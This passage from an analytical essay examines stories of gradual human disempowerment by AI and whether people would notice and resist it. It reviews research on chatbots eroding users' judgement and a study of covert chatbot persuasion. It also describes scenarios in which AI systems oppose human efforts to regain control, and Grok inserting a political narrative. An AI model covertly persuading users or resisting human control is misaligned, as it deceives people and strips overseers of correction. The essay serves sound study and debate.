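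Culture is a harder problem because if AI systems select the news, write the entertainment and act as advisers and companions, they help form the standards by which people judge whether they have lost anything. Kulveit and colleagues add that states could use AI to influence culture and behaviour in ways that make it harder for people to organise. In that case, people's failure to perceive the decline would make it harder for them to coordinate against it.

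The gradual AI disempowerment stories do not specify whether the failure to perceive or the failure to coordinate comes first. Their most direct answer is about coordination. According to them, limits on AI would probably serve mostly as stopgaps, and their success would depend on international agreement. The suggested measures could show people what they were losing, but a company could still gain by replacing them.

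### Insulated elites, lost skills and a boiling frog

In some accounts, the decline happens even if the people in charge understand it. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), named after the "resource curse" that leads some oil-rich states to neglect their citizens, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that governments and companies that earn their income from AI will lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people. This is elite insulation, as with the steward who lives on fish from another lake. Citizens may see what is happening and still have little leverage, because a strike does not threaten an employer who no longer needs workers.

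The comparison with oil also suggests that the outcome is not inevitable. Norway was already a well-governed democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Timing matters with AI too, because elites become insulated only as AI replaces people. Citizens would have the most leverage early on, before they had much to complain about.

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) also starts with bad incentives. Its setting is a government around 2049 that relies on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any intellectual work. "Policy myopia" is the habit of putting visible crises ahead of less visible risks. Sahoo treats it as more than a lapse of attention. An institution may know that preventing an economic collapse would do far more good than managing a visible employment crisis, and still fund the response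 to the employment crisis because that wins public attention. The American voters Healy and Malhotra studied gave politicians a similar incentive by rewarding disaster relief but not preparedness.

Sahoo then describes how this incentive could destroy the ability to notice the decline. Experts in long-term risks leave or move to emergency work. Human judgement looks slow and costly compared with AI, so officials delegate more, and after some decades nobody in government can challenge the machines' decisions. The systems keep applying the values of the period when they were built. Sahoo writes that "by the time human disempowerment became visible, it would be structurally irreversible."

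In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls to the point of no return within 15 to 20 years, or within 25 to 35 years if governments adopt standard safeguards such as formal ways to contest AI decisions. No such government has ever existed, so these numbers reflect the model's assumptions and are not a forecast.

Joshua Krook's *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) depends much less on bad incentives. Krook argues that once AI is better than people at making decisions, creating things and caring for others, relying on people for these tasks may no longer make sense. People then lose these skills through disuse, including the critical thinking they would need to see that something was wrong. Competition may speed this up, but it could also happen to someone with no rivals who finds it easier each time to ask the machine. This is mainly a failure to perceive, although people might also foresee the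 loss and accept it for convenience.

Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a sudden, "decisive" catastrophe with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms from AI gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative kind to the fable of the boiling frog, which stays in slowly heating water because it never notices the change.

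Kasirzadeh's scenario has more to do with threshold uncertainty, and less with a failure to perceive, than the boiling frog image suggests. The accumulating harms include severe security vulnerabilities and the erosion of economic and political structures, which people tend to notice and complain about as they happen. People could more easily miss how the harms combine, and how close society is to collapse as a result.

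### Which failure comes first?

Most of these accounts can be read as beginning with a failure to coordinate and adding a failure to perceive later. Christiano (2021) and Sahoo fit this reading best. Version 1a of the production web fits it fairly well, since competition drives the companies to automate before anyone loses track of them. This reading does not fit Christiano (2019), where elites are unsure from early on, or Krook, whose account does not require a failure to coordinate. Drago and Laine's account does not require a failure to perceive.

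The reading also leaves out the way many of the stories end. In Critch's story, people know exactly what has gone wrong but cannot stop it, and Clarke's fourth mechanism could defeat even a well-informed and united society. A better summary would be that competition usually starts the process, growing confusion often makes it harder to stop, and at the end people lack the means to reverse it. On this account, the best time to reach an agreement is early, while people can still understand the systems and switch them off, although that is also when the harm is least obvious.

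The accounts agree, but they are not independent. Clarke was explaining Christiano's first essay, Critch's story reminded Christiano to publish his second, Kulveit and colleagues cite Christiano, Critch and Kasirzadeh, and Sahoo builds on Kulveit and colleagues. Their agreement shows that competition is central to how these researchers think about the problem, but it is weak evidence that events would unfold in the order the accounts describe.

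| Account | Who notices, and when | What stops them | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano (2019), first part | Much of the public, vaguely and early; elites remain unsure | States that brake fall behind; no moment of consensus arrives | Both, from early on |
| Clarke | Some people, early | Competition, lobbying and ambiguity, then dependency and opposition by AI | Mostly coordination at first, then perception and lack of means |
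| Critch, version 1a | Boards have doubts midway; everyone is certain at the end | Competition and missing records, then well-defended factories that people depend on | Coordination, then perception, then lack of means |
| Critch, version 1c | Some people demand a shutdown midway; everyone is certain at the end | Countries with looser rules win business; a shutdown would mean civil war | Coordination, then lack of means |
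| Christiano (2021) | Many people, including defence officials, early | Nobody can stop alone; later, real warnings look like false ones | Coordination, then perception |
| Kasirzadeh | People may notice separate harms but not their combined effect | They do not know how close collapse is | Perception, mainly of the threshold |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Not specified | Competition and mutually reinforcing pressures; prosperity and AI-shaped culture hide the loss | Both, in no stated order |
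| Drago and Laine | Citizens and rulers may both notice | Rulers no longer need the citizens | Coordination (elite insulation) |
| Krook | Perhaps nobody, once skills have faded | People lose the judgement they would need | Perception |
| Sahoo | Institutions may know early; the full loss shows only at the end | Attention rewards visible crises; expertise then disappears | Coordination (short-term incentives), then perception and lack of means |

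## Would people notice a gradual loss of control to AI, and could they then act?

Several of the stories end with people who know what has gone wrong and can no longer do anything about it. A hopeful reader may find this hard to believe, since people complain loudly about much smaller losses and a slow change gives them years to respond. The hopeful argument has four premises:

1. People will be able to notice that they are losing influence.
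2. What they notice will become common knowledge.
3. Once it is common knowledge, people will act on it.
4. They will act in time.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so the argument is weaker than any single premise. If each had an 80 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. The chance of keeping control could be higher, because AI may never displace people in the way Kulveit and colleagues fear, or officials may act before the public notices anything. Talks on CFCs, for example, began before anyone had published the discovery of the ozone hole.

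### Do people notice?

Many Americans are already uneasy about AI. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent felt more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life, up from 37 per cent in 2021. Only 9 per cent felt more excited than concerned (Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

Nearly all of that increase came between the surveys of 2022 and 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. The figure has since stayed between 50 and 52 per cent, although AI has become far more capable and more people use it. Good Faith Media's *U.S. Adults Have Mixed Views of AI, Pew Study Finds* (2026) reports that 49 per cent of adults have tried a chatbot, up from 33 per cent in 2024. People may have reacted to a sudden change and then got used to a gradual one, as they did with the weather in the study by Moore and colleagues. But the survey question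 is crude, since someone who was slightly worried in 2023 and is very worried now would give the same answer both times.

Many people also feel they have little say. In a 2025 Pew survey, 57 per cent thought they had little or no control over the use of AI in their lives, and 61 per cent wanted more (The Verge Today, *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*). For healthcare, 53 per cent felt they had little or no control (Gleeson, 2026, *53% of US adults feel they have no say*). *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that people were fairly willing to let AI handle administrative and medical tasks but largely wanted a human to review its work. Of the tasks in the survey, they were least willing to let it decide insurance claims.

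The public is aware of AI, but it is less certain that people would notice a gradual loss of influence. Patients who feel powerless may have felt the same before hospitals used AI, and people can worry about jobs or privacy without noticing that governments have less reason to listen to voters. Surveys of the general public are also weak evidence of what ministers and company directors believe, and a failure to perceive the decline depends mainly on people like them, who could stop it.

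### Handing over judgement

People may also fail to notice a loss because it is pleasant. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. An AI classifier rated each conversation for the risk that the user would come away with false beliefs, adopt the chatbot's moral judgements in place of their own, or let it make a personal decision that did not reflect their values.

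Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, but that would still be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those on software. In some conversations, users asked the chatbot to write every line of their messages to a partner and apparently sent what it wrote. A few came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

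Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk, and to those in which they appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only where users had apparently acted on the chatbot's words or judgements against their own values, and the classifier often identified those cases by the user's regret. So people disliked losing control when they recognised it, but many seem not to have noticed.

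Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of conversations with moderate or severe risks rose, especially from about June 2025, although it stayed below 10 per cent. Part of the rise came from a shift towards personal topics, but the share also rose within those topics. They could not tell whether the chatbot had changed, users had grown more trusting, or different people had started leaving ratings.

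Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. They distinguish a person's loss of control from a society's. Someone who lets a chatbot write a love letter has lost no political power, and whole populations could lose influence while each person still thinks clearly. The ratings still cast doubt on the first premise, because they suggest that satisfaction is a poor guide to whether people are keeping control of their own decisions.

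### Could AI keep people from noticing?

Chatbots might also hide a loss of control by changing what people believe. In survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found that leading models changed political views more than standard campaign advertisements did (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*). However, people in such experiments have political conversations because researchers ask them to, and they may never start one in ordinary life.

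Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could change people's political views if it had to wait for an opening to argue. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided the participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

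| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in attitude (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly payment (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

The 1-point change is too small to distinguish from chance. The effect was weak partly because the chatbot seldom had an opening to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered it, even though the study included an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage it. The scarce openings do not fully explain the weak effect, because people whose earlier conversations offered more of them heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded.

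Users also partly noticed the persuasion. Those in the covert group were slightly more likely to think the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. More forceful persuasion would presumably be easier to detect. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about topics like baseball, which quickly became a public embarrassment.

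This supports the first premise, but the experiment covered one policy for eight weeks, and its participants knew they were in a study. If the covert effect kept adding up at the same rate, it would equal the effect of the open conversation after about 20 months. The weekly surveys showed no clear sign of such growth, but there were too few of them to rule it out. Velez and colleagues deliberately gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it to persuade. They also did not test the broader danger that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which AI shapes a whole culture over decades without anyone trying to push a particular opinion.

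### Who measures human influence?

Repeated measurements would be better evidence than people's impressions. No statistical agency appears to publish regular figures for AI's share of GDP or of major corporate decisions, two of the measures Kulveit and colleagues suggested. The historical part of the study by Sharma and colleagues comes closer to tracking a loss over time, but it covers individual users of one company's product.

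Economists already track labour's share of national income, which could show a slow decline fairly early. Suppose AI reduces the share by 0.2 percentage points a year, and the share also varies by about 1 point from year to year for unrelated reasons. By the formula used for the fish survey, the decline would be twice its standard error in the 11th year, when labour had lost only 2 of its 60 points. Recessions affect the share for several years at a time, so the real wait would be longer. Interpreting the fall would be harder than detecting it, because trade, monopoly and weaker unions can all have the same effect. If wages rise before they collapse, as in the model Kulveit and colleagues include, the measure could be reassuring for years.

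Political influence is harder to measure, but researchers have tried. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared American opinion on 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 with what the government then did. Average citizens' preferences had almost no effect once Gilens and Page accounted for those of richer people and organised interest groups. Critics replied that the middle class and the rich usually want the same policies, and that when they disagree the rich win only slightly more often. Repeating such a study every few years would show whether policy was moving further from what people wanted. The studies would also need to track what AI companies and automated firms wanted, which cannot be measured by surveying citizens.

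### Would the knowledge become common?

Concern about AI is widespread, but people may not know how widespread it is. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC in which about eight in ten Americans wanted AI to stay under human control. Pollsters usually ask people for their own opinions, not what they think others believe. Without answers to both questions, nobody can tell whether pluralistic ignorance about AI exists or how common it is.

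The climate research suggests what a survey might find. If people pull their estimates of any proportion towards the middle, as Tiede suggests, they will guess that fewer than eight in ten want human control, even if nothing specific to AI misleads them. Researchers would need to compare those guesses with guesses about unrelated majorities before attributing the underestimate to false pessimism about AI.

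People can learn from newspapers and polls that others are uneasy about AI, but they would have to share something more specific than unease for this knowledge to help them act. One person may be worried about unemployment, another about surveillance and a third about machines writing songs, and they may want incompatible remedies. The same poll found little confidence in either American political party to manage AI. In the marsh example, this would be like ten households who all dislike the silt but don't trust anyone to call the meeting.

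Even honest chatbots could make matters worse. Suppose every chatbot in a country gives its users the same accurate warning about their loss of influence. Each user reads it alone and has no sign that anyone else has seen it, as when the biologist wrote to each household privately. A television broadcast of the same warning would create more common knowledge, because viewers know that others are watching. As people get more of their news from private conversations with AI, they may become better informed but know less about what their neighbours know.

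Pollsters could add a question about what respondents think other people want, and news organisations could publish the answers beside the figures for what people actually want. This would be cheap compared with the other remedies in this debate. It would help most with problems in which people are waiting for others to join them, and much less with competition between companies.

### Would people resist?

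In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that such scenarios badly underestimate how people would respond, focusing on those by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Both describe *positive feedback*, in which one change strengthens the next, as when companies use profits from automation to lobby for more automation. Jedlička argues that they leave out *negative feedback*, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. In both scenarios, people slide towards disaster almost without opposition, although people have usually resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods.

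English textile workers known as Luddites smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand limits on AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance if AI displaces highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than earlier workers did. He also cites reactance, the psychological theory that people who feel they are losing a freedom become motivated to regain it. Others may defend AI because they grow attached to their AI companions or depend on the industry for work. This could lead to political conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals".

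Jedlička calls one possible result a "social singularity". The *technological singularity* is a hypothetical point at which AI progress causes a sudden transformation, for example because AI systems rapidly improve themselves. A social singularity would occur when people's expectation of that point became powerful enough to redirect AI development, possibly before the technology arrived. A prediction of disempowerment could then turn out false because it led people to prevent the disempowerment.

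The criticism is fair to the two papers he concentrates on, but less fair to some of the other stories. In version 1c of Critch's story, people do demand a shutdown, and in Christiano's second story, watchdogs win real changes for a while. Both writers include resistance and explain why it fails.

Jedlička's examples also show that resistance may not be enough. He acknowledges that the direct effects of the Luddites and the Swing rioters were often short-lived. The screenwriters did better, winning contract terms that restricted the studios' use of AI, but the studios still needed people to write scripts. Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens after that need disappears and strikes no longer put pressure on anyone.

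Jedlička also cites national differences as a reason to doubt a single worldwide slide. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and the Chinese government keeps tight control over its industry. These differences could leave people in charge in some places. But suppose that countries with strict rules make up a third of the world economy and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the rest grow by 10 per cent. After 20 years, the strict countries' share would have fallen to about 12 per cent. Whether national differences protect people therefore depends on how much the rules slow growth, which nobody yet knows.

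### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen is more sceptical still. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?*, he calls the paper by Kulveit and colleagues one of the smarter arguments he has seen but remains far from convinced. He questions whether humans were ever in control, since no one directs the evolution of a culture or an economy now, and argues that people cannot lose a power they never had.

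Kulveit and colleagues base their argument on society's need for people, which can disappear whether or not anyone ever steered society as a whole. Cowen's question does make the loss of control harder to measure, since ordinary citizens may have started with less influence than they imagine. If Gilens and Page are right, that influence was already low in the 1980s.

Cowen's second objection is that AI systems would have to work together against people. He writes that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, yet societies hardly ever unite this way, except against extreme criminals. American and Chinese AI systems seem unlikely to collude. He also points out that people were already copying DeepSeek, a Chinese model, for very small sums, which suggests that ownership of AI could be widespread. He therefore expects "checks and balances forever".

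This would be a strong reply to a story about a conspiracy, but in the gradual stories AI-run companies push people aside by competing with one another, without any agreement to do so. The lone individual today is also protected by employers and shops competing for their work and money, which Cowen does not mention. If people had neither to offer, rival AI companies could check each other's power without having any reason to look after people. The objection is stronger on widely spread ownership. A household that owned a share of the machines would still have an income and some influence, as long as the law kept protecting its property.

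### AI advisers that warn people and help them agree

AI itself might solve the problem. If AI systems served their users, anyone could ask an AI adviser where society was heading and what to do about it, and these advisers could negotiate agreements faster than diplomats. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a version of this objection when Kulveit and colleagues published their paper. He doubted that people would gradually lose control if developers could align each AI system with its designers' intentions at little extra cost.

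David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, replied that this might be enough. But he expected races to the bottom to remain hard to avoid, because competition takes place on so many levels, and he thought the outcome would depend on how hard it was to coordinate. If it was too hard, people might see the danger clearly and still fail to avoid it. Other commenters added that an AI adviser pursues its own user's goals, which may not take into account the effects on everyone else, and that a loss of control can feel like a gain. Someone who types one sentence and gets back a finished film may feel powerful, even though the machine made nearly all the choices.

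Advisers could solve the ten households' problem at the silting marsh in an afternoon by confirming with one another that every household would come. On the extra nets, an honest adviser would have to tell each household that it would be 8 better off setting one, whatever the others did. The advisers could still draft an agreement and watch every boat, which would make a fine easy to enforce. That would help a great deal, since monitoring is one of Ostrom's conditions. But the households would still have to accept the fine, and an adviser that served the steward would recommend selling all ten licences.

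People would also have to want frank advice. Companies train chatbots partly with *preference models*, programs that predict which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts meant to elicit answers that take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model to choose among them. This did not make answers that take over the user's judgement much more or less common. The result is better than users' own ratings might have suggested, but it also means that ordinary training of this kind will not reliably produce an adviser that tells people to think for themselves.

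Even a frank AI adviser may seldom get the chance to warn anyone. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that only 8 per cent of American adults used chatbots to get such information. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 6 per cent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Because people seldom discuss these subjects with chatbots, they are less exposed to covert persuasion, but they would also be less likely to hear a warning they hadn't asked for. A chatbot that kept raising the subject would probably annoy them. But one open conversation had a large effect in the experiment, so advisers could be very persuasive once people chose to ask.

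### The 2026 dispute over the pace of AI

A current dispute partly tests the third premise, because many of the people involved have named a danger in public. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Because the letter is public, the people who signed it can see that others in the industry share their concern, which they could not see if everyone kept their doubts private.

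Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk. Amodei's November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, would legally require leading AI companies to assess risks and accept outside testing, with evaluators working inside the companies. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause.

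The people who hold these views run competing companies, and their position resembles that of the households with the nets. A company that waited alone for 90 days would give its rivals a 90-day advantage. A law that bound every American company would remove that problem within the country, much as the binding vote did in the experiment by Hauser and colleagues. It would not bind companies abroad, which is one reason the employees called for an international effort in their letter.

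David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The charge is that large companies want rules that smaller rivals will struggle to meet. The suspicion is reasonable for any industry that asks for regulation, and outside evaluators and compulsory assessments would probably cost a small company proportionally more. But it does not settle whether the danger is real. A company can profit from a rule that is also needed, so it is sensible to examine who the rule covers and what it costs them. Clarke's list of mechanisms includes the opposite worry, that companies will capture regulators to prevent limits. Each side can therefore accuse the other of serving private interests, which makes a public warning less effective even when everyone has heard it.

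Countries in an international agreement would also need a way to check that the others were complying. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that this was possible for nuclear weapons because inspectors could make physical measurements. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. No comparable instrument can show what an AI system will do. AI also changes faster than negotiators usually work, and private companies lead its development. Fujimoto and Benz write mainly about military AI, and suggest that measures to build confidence, such as sharing information about research, may be more realistic at first than binding limits.

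The dispute over pacing is mostly about rapid progress, particularly AI systems that quickly build much stronger ones, so it cannot show how people would respond to slowly losing their economic and political importance. If anything, rapid progress should be the easier case, because the danger is dramatic, a handful of companies are responsible, and their leaders have publicly supported slowing down. Amodei's plan was still only a proposal in early December, but the debate was only a few months old, and even the quick agreement on CFCs took longer.

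### Handing decisions over on purpose

The third premise assumes that people who notice a loss of control will want to prevent it, but some may welcome it. On 25 November 2026 Axios reported, in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, supported keeping humans in charge. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (November 2026), Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favoured surrendering free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

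There are serious arguments for handing some decisions to AI. If an AI system made fewer fatal mistakes than doctors or drivers, requiring a human to decide would lead to more deaths. Amodei distinguished delegating tasks, such as driving a car, from letting AI govern. The distinction is clear at the extremes, but people could hand over hiring, lending, policing and the drafting of laws one task at a time, each for a good reason, and end up with a society that AI largely runs. Insurance claims are already close to the line between delegating and governing, since deciding one is a routine task for the insurer but may determine whether a patient gets treatment.

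A deliberate handover of control to AI could be a chosen decline. The November dispute does not meet the test applied to the Aral Sea, because it concerns what some employees believe, and nobody has decided to hand over control. It does show that informed people could foresee a handover and disagree about whether it would be a loss. More measurement or publicity would not resolve that disagreement.

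Who made the choice would also matter, as it did at the Aral Sea. If a few companies or officials handed important decisions to AI against the wishes of the eight in ten Americans who want human control, this would be elite insulation from the public's point of view. An irreversible choice would also bind later generations, who never agreed to it.

### Would action come in time?

Delay matters more if dependence on AI makes it costlier to change course. Suppose people would give up to 30 per cent of a year's income to regain control, and regaining it costs 1 per cent of a year's income for every percentage point of essential work AI has taken over. If AI takes over 3 points a year, regaining control is worth the cost only for the first ten years. A society that took seven years to notice the problem, and then acted as quickly as governments did on CFCs, would succeed just in time. One that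 took forty years to respond to a clear report, as the irrigators of Wichita County did, would act decades too late.

The calculation leaves out the loss of skills. If people forget how to do the work, each percentage point becomes harder to recover, and they would have less than ten years. If adoption were slower, at 1 point a year, they would have thirty years, which supports Christiano's view that slower change would be less frightening.

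People might not have to take the work back, however. They could leave the machines running and change whose instructions the machines follow, as a new owner does with a factory. That could be far less disruptive than going without AI, and it is the best reason to think dependence need not be fatal. It would require machines that accept new instructions and a government or court with the power to give them. People have lost both by the end of Critch's story.

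Jedlička accepts that events could follow the scenarios of gradual loss of control for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them. He adds that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order, and that past societies' success in correcting their mistakes doesn't guarantee future success, because they never faced machines more intelligent than themselves. Unrest after five years of automation could therefore end very differently from unrest after forty, even if people were equally angry.

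Institutions could test how close a society is to being unable to manage without AI, which nobody can observe directly. A hospital could run a ward for a day without AI, and a ministry could have its staff draft and check a budget unaided. If the work took twice as long, officials would have a rough measure of their dependence, and if nobody could do it, they would learn that before an emergency. Such drills take time and money that a competitor could save by skipping them, so they would probably have to be compulsory.
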